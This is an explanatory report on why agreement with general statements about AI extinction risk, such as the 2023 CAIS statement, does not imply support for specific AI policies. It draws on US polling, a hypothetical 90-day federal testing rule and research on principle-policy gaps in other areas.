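# From concern about AI risk to support for AI policy: how to read general statements of priority

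## What general statements about AI risk say and what a policy adds

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm, including, at the extreme, human extinction. Since 2023, scientists, company executives and politicians have signed public statements about it, and polling organisations have asked whether the public agrees. Most of these are general statements of concern, which say that AI risk is serious or should be a priority but don't specify a measure, who would enforce it or what it would cost. A specific policy, such as a pause on training new models or a licence for developers, sets out what must happen, who must do it, who enforces it and what it costs or forbids.

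Agreement with a general statement about AI risk and support for a policy do not imply each other. One person may hold that AI risk should be a global priority alongside nuclear war and still reject every proposed policy. Another may want strict rules for AI companies and think the talk of extinction is absurd. In this report, "the gap" means the difference between endorsing the general priority and supporting a specific policy that would act on it.

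### The statement of May 2023

The best-known general statement is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and advocacy. Its signatories hold that the world should treat lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity as "a global priority", alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

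More than 300 people had signed the statement by the day of publication, according to Fortune (2023). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sorts them into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures". The scientists include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The notable figures include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. CAIS confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt that they are genuine, but they don't show what the signatories' companies then did about the risk.

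The Center for AI Safety kept the sentence short on purpose. In a preamble, it explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared the concern. An executive who would accept light licensing and a professor who wants a moratorium can both sign the sentence because it mentions neither policy. A long list of signatures is therefore evidence of how widely the concern has spread among experts, but very weak evidence of support for any particular law.

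Even the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't specify a policy. Governments deal with pandemics through disease surveillance and vaccines, and with nuclear weapons through deterrence, inspections and treaties. Someone can agree that AI risk is a priority alongside these without deciding which tools to use, how much money to spend or who should provide it.

The press release went further than the statement. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions, and he called for an effort on the level of past cooperation against nuclear war. But the signatories signed only the one sentence. Readers of an open letter should separate the text that people signed from the text that its organisers published around it.

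### The first poll on the statement

Within days, on 2 and 3 June 2023, the US think tank Rethink Priorities polled the public about the sentence through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for paid studies. Of the 2,503 people in the sample, 2,407 completed the questions and passed two attention checks. The invitation described only a survey about current attitudes, so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to join.

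Volunteers on a website still differ from the country as a whole, and pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of everyone else agree with a claim. The raw result is 62%, and weighting the groups by their true shares of the population gives 58%. Rethink Priorities used a related but more elaborate method. It modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicted an answer for every combination of those traits, and added up the predictions in the proportions found in the US adult population. Neither method can correct for a difference that nobody measured, and an online poll cannot reach people who never go online.

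Each respondent rated the statement twice, once for agreement and once for support, in random order. After adjustment, 59% of US adults agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. On the support scale, 58% supported the statement, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them were still in favour.

The same people expressed less concern when asked about their daily lives. An estimated 68% worried at most a little day to day about the negative effects of AI, down from 71% in April, before CAIS published its statement. Rethink Priorities also expressed the change as a 52% chance that a randomly chosen adult from June would be more worried than one from April, where 50% means no difference. Daily worry is only a rough measure of priority, though, since many people want their government to prevent nuclear war but rarely think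 about it.

Respondents also estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median (the middle answer) was 15% and the mean (the average) was 26%. These figures can differ this much because a few high answers pull up the mean. For example, if ten people answered 1, 1, 1, 5, 15, 15, 30, 50, 60 and 80%, the most common answer would be 1%, the median 15% and the mean just under 26%. A headline saying that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction would describe almost nobody in that group.

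The format of the question also affected the answers. In its April survey, Rethink Priorities offered a scale in words, and about 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When adults were given a percentage scale in June, only 13% chose zero, and half gave 15% or more. Many adults probably had no settled number to report, since it is unlikely that so many changed their minds in two months.

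Elsey and Moss, who wrote up the poll, warned that the 59% agreement with the statement might not carry over to specific policies that would make AI risk a priority comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. People might also support concrete actions against AI risk without agreeing that it is of comparable concern. The published part of the poll could not settle either point because it included no question about a policy. The think tank's April survey had found that most US adults favoured regulating AI and even pausing some kinds of AI development, but separate surveys cannot show how much the two majorities overlap.

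### General concern in 2026

General concern about AI is widespread and, where pollsters have repeated a question, fairly steady. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to choose "too quickly". The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported a similar figure, 63%, in February.

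The AP-NORC Center also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave protecting workers the same rating. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and economic growth this highly, as did about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many respondents must have rated several aims as highly important. Human control and competition with China may conflict when a government has to decide whether to hold back a new model, and the ratings don't show which aim a respondent would sacrifice.

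This poll has a more reliable sample than the one from Prolific. The AP-NORC Center uses a probability panel, for which researchers invite randomly selected households rather than waiting for volunteers. AP-NORC (2026) also weighted the answers in its July 2026 poll, using benchmarks from a government population survey and the 2024 presidential election results. Random selection allows the pollsters to calculate a margin of error, which for this poll is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. If they drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 2.9 points of the whole population's answer. The 64% therefore represents a range of roughly 61% to 67%. The margin covers only the chance variation that comes from sampling. It doesn't include other errors, such as the effect of a leading question, which can shift a result by much more than 2.9 points.

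A second series comes closer to policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a probability panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February and March, 65% answered "too little". In June and July, 68% did, while 22% answered "about the right amount" and 8% "too much".

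The change from 65% to 68% is too small to establish a rise. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is at most 98/√*n* percentage points, or 2.7 points for the 1,320 adults in the summer survey. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which adds uncertainty. Pollsters express this as a design effect, here 1.67, and multiply the margin by its square root, about 1.29. The result is 3.5 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 790 people. A comparison of two surveys carries the uncertainty of both, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center puts the change between a fall of 2.1 points and a rise of 7.2, a range that includes zero.

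Results for subgroups need even more care, because the samples are smaller and the definitions can change. The summer survey included 157 independents, for whom the same arithmetic gives a margin of about ten points. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on the spring survey, reported that 72% of independents answered "too little". The later table of full results gives 61% for the same survey, probably because it counts people who gave no party as independents. Where a release and a table of full results differ, the table is the better guide, because it gives the wording and the size of each group.

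The spring release also has evidence that concern about AI and support for regulation don't always go together, in either direction. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% wanted more regulation than the government had provided. Among those who expected a very positive effect, 43% did. That second group had only roughly 90 people, so the 43% could be off by about a dozen points. Even so, a substantial minority of the people most optimistic about AI seem to want more rules, and a poll that asked only about concern would miss them.

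Opinion on something concrete can also change while general opinion about AI does not. Between spring and summer, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, well outside the margin of error, while the share who expected AI to harm the country did not change measurably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* shows a similar difference between general and local views when respondents are compared by personal use of AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, against 29% of heavy users, yet the two groups opposed local data centers at nearly the same rate (64% and 60%). People may oppose a nearby data center because of worries about electricity bills or land that have little to do with extinction, so these figures don't measure support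 for AI safety policy. They do suggest that people judge a local data center on different grounds from AI in general.

### What a policy adds

Mandatory testing before release, stated as a principle ("companies should test AI for safety"), is nearly as general as the CAIS statement. Under a hypothetical specific version, starting in July 2028, no company could release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) in the United States until a federal agency had tested it for dangerous capabilities. The company would pay for the tests and wait up to 90 days for the result. This rule adds five things to the principle, and each of them can change who supports it.

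A policy first adds an instrument. Lawmakers could require a licence or make companies pay for harm, and a person who wants "regulation" may support only one of these. Naming an instrument need not reduce support. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for a Harvard centre wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause in developing it until developers prove it safe.

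People tend to agree less about who should enforce caution on AI than about the need for it. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* preferred careful development of AI to a rapid push to stay ahead of countries like China. When asked who should oversee the technology, 28% of the poll's respondents chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. A supporter of caution who trusts only the industry to oversee AI would have good reason to vote against a federal testing agency. In the Annenberg survey of spring 2026, 52% preferred the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were not sure. Answers also depend on the options offered. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey could choose scientific organisations, and they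 placed international scientific bodies and national regulators ahead of technology companies.

The testing rule burdens more people than the companies that pay the fees. Users wait three months for a better product, and a small developer may decide that the American market is not worth the trouble. A country that makes its own companies wait also gives up some speed against foreign rivals, and it may miss the chance to share a common standard with other countries if it writes its own tests. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reports that in May 2026 nearly 8 in 10 voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but they split almost evenly on working with other countries, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate with them and 49% wanting it to act alone.

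Finally, a policy includes a date. Some people who accept testing from 2028 would oppose starting it next month, because the agency doesn't exist yet. Others would think 2028 is far too late.

### Six steps from agreement to action

Between nodding at a sentence and changing what a government does there are several distinct attitudes, and a poll usually measures one of them. For the testing rule they are:

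1. **Agreeing that it matters.** The person accepts that AI risk deserves serious attention.
2. **Wanting regulation.** The person thinks the government should do more about AI, in whatever form.
3. **Backing one instrument.** The person favours mandatory testing by a federal agency.
4. **Backing it at a cost.** The person still favours it after hearing about the 90-day wait and the advantage it may hand to foreign companies.
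5. **Ranking it high.** The person wants lawmakers to deal with it before other matters, such as prices or health care.
6. **Acting on it.** The person votes, donates or writes to a representative because of it.

The 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement belong at step one, as do the 64% who find AI's development too fast. The Annenberg 68% measures step two, and the 74% for a bipartisan agency measures step three. Not everyone starts at step one. The optimists who want more regulation are at step two without much of step one, and a truck driver who fears for his job may back a testing rule, and vote on it, with no opinion about extinction. So the figure for one step can't be estimated by subtracting a few points from the figure for another, and each step needs its own survey question.

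The sixth step also depends on voters having somebody to vote for. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% the Republican Party.

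## Reasons to accept the priority and reject a policy

Someone who calls AI risk a global priority and then opposes a law meant to reduce it can look inconsistent or insincere. They may be neither, because several further beliefs lie between the priority and the law. For a measure such as the 90-day testing rule, the full argument runs:

1. Reducing AI risk is a priority.
2. This measure would reduce the risk.
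3. Its cost is acceptable.
4. No better measure is on offer.
5. The enforcer is trustworthy.

If all five premises hold, the government should adopt the measure. The CAIS statement covers only the first. The importance of a problem determines how valuable a solution would be, but it doesn't show that a particular proposal would solve it. A doctor who ranks cancer first among diseases can still refuse to prescribe a drug that doesn't shrink tumours. Similarly, a person can consistently accept premise 1, deny any one of the other four and reject the measure.

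### Doubts about effect, cost and alternatives

One reason to doubt that a measure would work is foreign competition. Suppose the United States halts the training of frontier models and China doesn't. Chinese companies then build the dangerous models, perhaps a year or two later, and American regulators have no authority over them. American companies have also lost the lead that would have let them spend time on safety. Someone who takes extinction seriously would then have reason to reject the pause, because it wouldn't reduce that risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he expects China to gain an advantage.

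This objection assumes that China would keep developing AI while other countries paused. If China would join a global pause, the question becomes whether anyone could enforce it, and some critics argue that only a world government could. A commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that states have mostly contained nuclear weapons without a world government. The comparison works well for large data centers, which inspectors can find, but less well for algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide.

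A pause could also create problems later. If chip makers and researchers keep working during it, the first models trained afterwards may be a bigger jump than steady progress would have produced. Supporters can answer that the pause should cover chips and algorithms too, but that would make the policy far more expensive, so defending premise 2 this way makes the argument depend more on premise 3.

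Rules written now may also miss the danger. The hypothetical testing rule requires tests before release, for capabilities that officials already know how to test. A company could use an untested model internally for months, and a disaster could start during that time. A model might also pass every test but have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Someone with these worries may think the rule is worse than no rule, because a federal pass mark would reassure people without good reason.

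In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now alive will die of something, and a safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so people who die during a delay lose that chance. He concludes that if only the interests of existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

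A simplified calculation shows where this comes from. According to the LessWrong forum post *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes a lifespan of about 1,400 years after success, the average if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone with 40 years left who accepts a 20% chance of immediate death would then have an expected lifespan of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. Going ahead gives them a longer expected lifespan than never building the technology, as long as the risk is below about 97%.

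Waiting 90 days is very different from never going ahead, though. If 1 in 100 people die in an ordinary year, about 1 in 400 die in 90 days. The wait then saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if the tests lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to just under 19.8%. The surgery argument is therefore strong against a pause of many decades but very weak against a short delay that makes the technology even slightly safer. Bostrom himself prefers, under many of the assumptions he tries, to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

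The conclusion also leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this narrow standpoint is the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as favouring acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

A person can accept the priority and still reject licensing because they prefer another measure. Suppose a licence costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 50% for one that takes in $40 million. Small firms leave the market. The large ones that remain know more about the technology than the officials who supervise them, and they help write the next version of the rules. A person who expects this may prefer liability, which makes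 companies pay for the harm they cause, or a licence that only the largest developers need.

Others would put their effort elsewhere. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint on AI capabilities from progress in safety research and the evaluation of risks. Someone could want governments to pay for research and evaluation before restraining anybody. One test of whether this is a real preference or an excuse is whether the person would back the alternative if it came to a vote. Often the only alternative to a flawed bill is no bill at all, and premise 4 concerns measures that somebody could adopt.

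### Doubts about the enforcer

In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. A voter who thinks AI could end humanity but lacks that confidence has a coherent reason to oppose a federal testing agency.

Confidence also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026. The overall change was small because the parties moved in opposite directions. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The most likely explanation is that the presidency changed hands between the two surveys. Someone's view of premise 5 can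 therefore reverse after an election even if their view of AI doesn't change.

Yet many people who distrust the government still want it to do more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans from October. 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centers, and 59% distrusted the national government on this issue. At least 37% must have held both views, since the two shares add up to 137%. One reason may be that they trust the companies even less, since 71% of respondents had no trust at all in big technology firms to act in society's interest on data centers.

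Many people would prefer an enforcer outside both government and industry. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked adults in October to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts came first, with 48%. A new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration had 33%, AI companies and an international organisation each had 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of those listed. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) also describes trust in independent experts across party lines.

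A respondent could trust a federal agency and still rank three other bodies above it, so the 33% doesn't mean that two-thirds oppose an agency. The 48% is hard to turn into a law because experts can examine a model and publish what they find, but they can't block its release unless a legislature gives them that power, which would make them a kind of agency themselves. A bill that puts experts in charge of the tests and a federal official in charge of the penalties might keep or lose these people's support, and the answers to this question don't show which.

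Groups that are more in favour of caution sometimes prefer a less strict enforcer. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and voters over 65 to want slow, careful development, but they leaned towards letting the technology industry oversee itself. Men and older voters preferred Congress.

Two academic studies have tested whether trust in government predicts support for rules. One of them, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), analysed answers that 1,099 US adults gave in mid-2023. Among people with similar demographic traits and similar trust in AI and AI companies, those whose trust in government was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) showed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.20 more for banning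 its most advanced forms. These figures fell to 0.16 and 0.12 when the researchers also accounted for perceived risk.

This is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it first appears. Before any adjustment, the correlation between the trust measure and support for a slowdown was only −0.05, partly because people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies. In addition, two of the three questions behind the measure were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. That is a belief about whether rules would work, so it belongs with premise 2.

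Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no link between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation. The five premises would predict this, since the question named no enforcer. They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They chose government control only about 3 points more often than self-regulation by companies, and in Brazil they slightly preferred self-regulation. On average, then, a proposal's aim matters more than its enforcer, but an average of 3 points could still include people who would accept or reject a proposal because of its enforcer alone.

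Doubts about a policy's effect and doubts about its enforcer can also reinforce each other. Someone who rejects a national pause because they think it would help China may support an international one only if they trust a foreign or international enforcer. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that, across 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the European Union.

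### How small doubts add up

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 59% of a population accept premise 1, the same share that agreed with the CAIS statement in June 2023. If 80% of them also accept premise 2, 47% of the population remain. If 80% of those accept premise 3, 38% remain. Premise 4 reduces this to 30% and premise 5 to 24%:

0.59 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.24

Even though 80% of the people who considered each premise accepted it, less than a quarter of the population came to support the policy this way. The 80% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The share of the population would be 39% if 90% accepted each premise, and 14% if 70% did. For the share to reach half, about 96% would have to accept each of the four premises.

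It also matters whether the same people hold all the doubts. Suppose 80% of the people in the 59% accept each of the four later premises. Then 47% of the population accept the whole argument if the same fifth of the group rejects all four premises, but only 12% do if a different fifth rejects each one. Separate polls on each premise would give the same results in both cases, so a pollster has to ask the same respondents about all four.

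### Other routes to the same policy

Measured support for AI policies is often far above 24%. In the Harris poll, for example, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency. Part of the difference may arise because a short question doesn't bring the doubts to mind. But many supporters never needed the argument from AI risk. If 24% of a population supported the agency because of that argument, about two-thirds of everyone else would have to support it for other reasons to bring the total to 74%.

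Worry about jobs is one reason people may support AI policy. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, found that 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed in December 2025 that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. It also found that 63% agreed that AI would expose young people to harmful content, which gives parents a separate reason to want rules. Both items asked people only to agree or disagree with a worrying claim, a format that tends to inflate agreement, so the true shares may be lower. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 worry about jobs was especially pronounced among people who wanted the government to restrict AI.

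Others dislike the companies. CBS News links the widespread demand for government restrictions to a belief that AI companies won't manage the technology responsibly on their own. Someone who objects to what these firms do with personal data could support licensing them for that reason, without having an opinion on whether AI can escape human control.

Figures from Navigator Research give a lower limit on the number of people who want AI regulated for reasons other than extinction. Two-thirds of adults (66%) wanted more regulation of AI. When asked for their two greatest concerns, 44% included safety and security, a category that covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Even if all of that 44% wanted more regulation, at least 22% of adults wanted it but worried more about other things, such as the economy or fake content. The real number is probably much higher,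 because the safety category combined scams with threats to humanity.

People's reasons for supporting a policy affect how they respond when its details change. The testing rule requires checks for dangerous capabilities but does nothing for a truck driver whose employer buys self-driving trucks. He may back it in a poll because it seems likely to slow AI companies, then lose interest when a rival bill offers retraining or limits on automation. A parent who wants protection for children may likewise lose interest when another bill offers it.

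### Rejecting the statement and backing the policy

Someone can also disagree with the CAIS statement but support a measure against AI risk. In August 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the reasons for disagreement. The think tank recruited 1,101 US adults through Prolific, none of whom had taken its earlier AI surveys. They rated the statement and briefly explained their answer in their own words. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could fall under several themes.

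The last column of this table gives, as an illustration, a policy that someone with each objection could support without contradiction.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | A policy they could still support |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | A testing rule that takes little money from those priorities |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Rules against fraud or state surveillance |
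| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | A testing rule that starts in several years |
| Humans will keep control | 8.8% | Regulation that keeps them in control |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Light rules that don't delay useful products |

Some of the people in the first row objected only to the comparison with war and pandemics. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Another found its risks worth considering, "but not to that extreme". War and pandemics also set quite different standards. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* describes an earlier survey in which 42% of adults picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and only 8% picked a pandemic. A person could easily rank AI above pandemics but below nuclear war and not know how to answer.

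Others in that row named climate change, often because they thought it more urgent. Respondents younger than the median were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% against 28%), but the researchers had not planned this comparison and advised others to confirm the result with a larger sample.

A few of those who expected humans to keep control disagreed with the statement because they assumed AI would be regulated. One saw no risk of extinction "as long as AI is being regulated". A pollster would count this person as an opponent of the priority, although their view depends on somebody adopting a policy.

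The percentages are rough. Even if the 342 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about five points, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the answers to match the population. People don't always know why they hold a view, so some of these explanations may be justifications they thought of afterwards. The survey shows that the objections are compatible with supporting a policy, but it had no question about a specific policy, so it doesn't show how many objectors would support one.

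The most common objection to calling AI risk a priority is also the easiest to reconcile with support for a policy. Calling something a global priority means ranking it against other problems, but to support a law, a person only needs to think it does more good than harm. Most people support many laws on subjects they would never rank near the top. In Navigator Research's October poll, three times as many adults wanted more regulation of AI as placed AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

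## General principles and specific choices on other issues

Polling on AI policy goes back only a few years, but researchers have compared general and specific opinions on other subjects since at least the 1950s. Support falls on some subjects and rises on others when researchers ask about a specific measure instead of a general principle.

### Democracy and the size of government

Political theorists once commonly claimed that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested this on a random 1% of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers asked voters whether they agreed with five abstract statements, such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions." They also asked about ten specific applications of these principles,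 such as whether a Communist should be allowed to give a speech in the city in favour of Communism.

Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with the abstract statements. None of the ten applications had 90% of voters on the same side, and on six, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Majorities contradicted the principles on four applications in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers to every question. But although nearly everyone had agreed that all citizens should have an equal chance to influence policy, 75.8% of these voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects.

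The wording may account for part of the drop. The democratic answer was "agree" for all five abstract statements but "disagree" for six of the ten applications, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would look more democratic on the first set than on the second. But majorities in both towns also rejected an application for which the democratic answer was "agree", the right of a doctors' association to get its members to vote as a bloc. Two university towns also can't represent the country, and Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, questioned both the theory and the evidence. The size of the drop matters more than the exact percentages, and it is too large for wording alone to explain easily.

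Another explanation is that each specific case raises an issue the general principle leaves out. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who endorsed free speech in general but would silence a Communist were reacting to Communism. Similarly, someone who agrees that companies should test AI models may judge the hypothetical 90-day testing rule by their view of the federal government, because the question mentions a "federal agency".

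People's actions also differed from their stated opinions. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet white residents had made no effort to obstruct a Black candidate who campaigned for that office a few months earlier. People may not act on their opposition to something, just as they may not act on their support.

Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril found a gap in the opposite direction in Gallup surveys from 1964 and published the results as a book in 1967. They asked general questions about government interference and self-reliance, and others about particular spending programmes. Salon's *Tea party phonies doing the conservative zigzag and right wing flip flop* (2014) reports their main result, that 50% of Americans were conservative on the general questions and 65% were liberal on the programmes. At least 15% must therefore have been both. In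 *Political Beliefs and Public Opinion* (1971), Free described the majority as ideologically conservative but "operationally liberal".

According to Mayday Bookstore's *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (2017), 76% agreed that anyone who is fit for work and wants a job can get one and live on the pay, and 75% agreed that the federal government was responsible for reducing unemployment, so at least 51% agreed with both. A person could think that jobs exist for those who look hard enough and still want the government to make the search easier, though Free and Cantril saw a contradiction in such answers.

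Questions about programmes also tend to mention the benefit and leave out the tax that pays for it, which makes a specific programme easier to support than the general principle. Support therefore does not always shrink as a proposal becomes more detailed. For example, a poll question about whether government regulates business too much could underestimate support for a rule against AI products that harm children.

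### Racial equality and the principle-implementation gap

The longest-running debate among researchers about why people endorse a principle but reject measures to implement it concerns race. The review *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality* describes the pattern that gave the gap its name, in which white Americans accept equality as an ideal yet reject interventions designed to achieve it. By the 1970s few of them defended segregated schools, but many still opposed busing, which integrated schools by sending children to schools outside their own neighbourhoods.

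There are at least four explanations for why people who endorsed racial equality opposed busing. They may have been prejudiced against Black people. They may have objected to government intervention in general. They may have wanted to spare their own children a long bus ride. Or their endorsement of equality may have been shallow, because agreeing with a widely accepted principle is easy.

Self-interest predicts policy opinions surprisingly poorly. In 1979, David Sears, Carl Hensler and Leslie Speer tested whether it explained white opposition to school busing, using a national survey of the 1972 election. White respondents whose children might be bused were not significantly more opposed than other white respondents. Racial intolerance and political conservatism both strongly predicted opposition.

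That left prejudice and objections to government, which are hard to separate because the same person often holds both. In *Why Do White Americans Oppose Race-Targeted Policies?* (2009), Joshua Rabinowitz and colleagues used a measure called symbolic racism, which covers beliefs such as that Black Americans would do as well as whites if they tried harder. Among white people with similar ideologies and views on limited government, those who scored higher on it were more opposed to policies that help Black people. In an experiment that varied who a policy helped, symbolic racism predicted opinions of the policy when it helped Black people but not when it helped women. If the measure had only captured a dislike of government help, it should have predicted opposition in both cases.

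This is good evidence that prejudice matters, but it doesn't show that everyone who objects to government action is prejudiced. Conservatism also predicted opposition to busing in the 1979 study. Some of the gap probably comes from people who sincerely support equality and sincerely object to government action.

The gap between supporting a principle and supporting policies that apply it also appears in South Africa. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* reports a telephone survey of 1,917 Black and white South Africans. White respondents continued to resist policies to undo the injustices of apartheid, though those with better experiences of contact with Black people resisted them less. This is a correlation, so the contact may have changed their minds, or people who already supported the policies may have sought more contact.

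Shallow endorsement is the hardest explanation to test. One approach is to look at private choices, because an objection to government could explain why people don't support policies that match their principles, but not why their private lives don't match them. *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes* compares people's support for diversity in the abstract with their support for policies that promote it and with how much distance they keep from other groups in their private lives. SciPod's *The Gap Between Support for Diversity in Principle and in Practice* reports that race, political views and prejudiced attitudes left much of the variation in both gaps unexplained.

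Gap scores of this kind call for some caution. The researchers rated agreement with the principle and support for the policies on scales with the same endpoints, then took the difference. But someone who scores 5 out of 5 on a vague principle and 4 out of 5 on a demanding policy may be consistent, because it is much easier to strongly agree with the principle. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how demanding the researchers made the policies they asked about.

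The experiment that changed the beneficiaries is the most useful model for polls on AI policy. Suppose a pollster describes the same 90-day tests to two random halves of a sample, but tells one half that a federal agency would enforce them and the other that a body of independent scientists would. If support is much higher in the half told about the scientists, many opponents object to the agency but would accept the tests. If support is equally low in both halves, opponents object to something else, perhaps the delay.

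### Why general attitudes predict particular acts badly

Psychologists ran into a related problem when they tried to predict people's behaviour from their reported attitudes. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) recounts that only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants refused them service. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these establishments would accept Chinese guests, 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

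The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, so this doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But a 1969 review of 42 studies that followed the same individuals found an average correlation of only about 0.15 between attitudes and behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* that many of these studies had measured the wrong attitude. They described any act by four elements: action, target, context and time. An example is voting for (action) the testing rule (target) in a state referendum (context) next November (time). Under their compatibility principle, an attitude predicts an act well only if both are equally specific on these elements, above all on the target and the action. An attitude to "AI risk" has a very broad target and no action.

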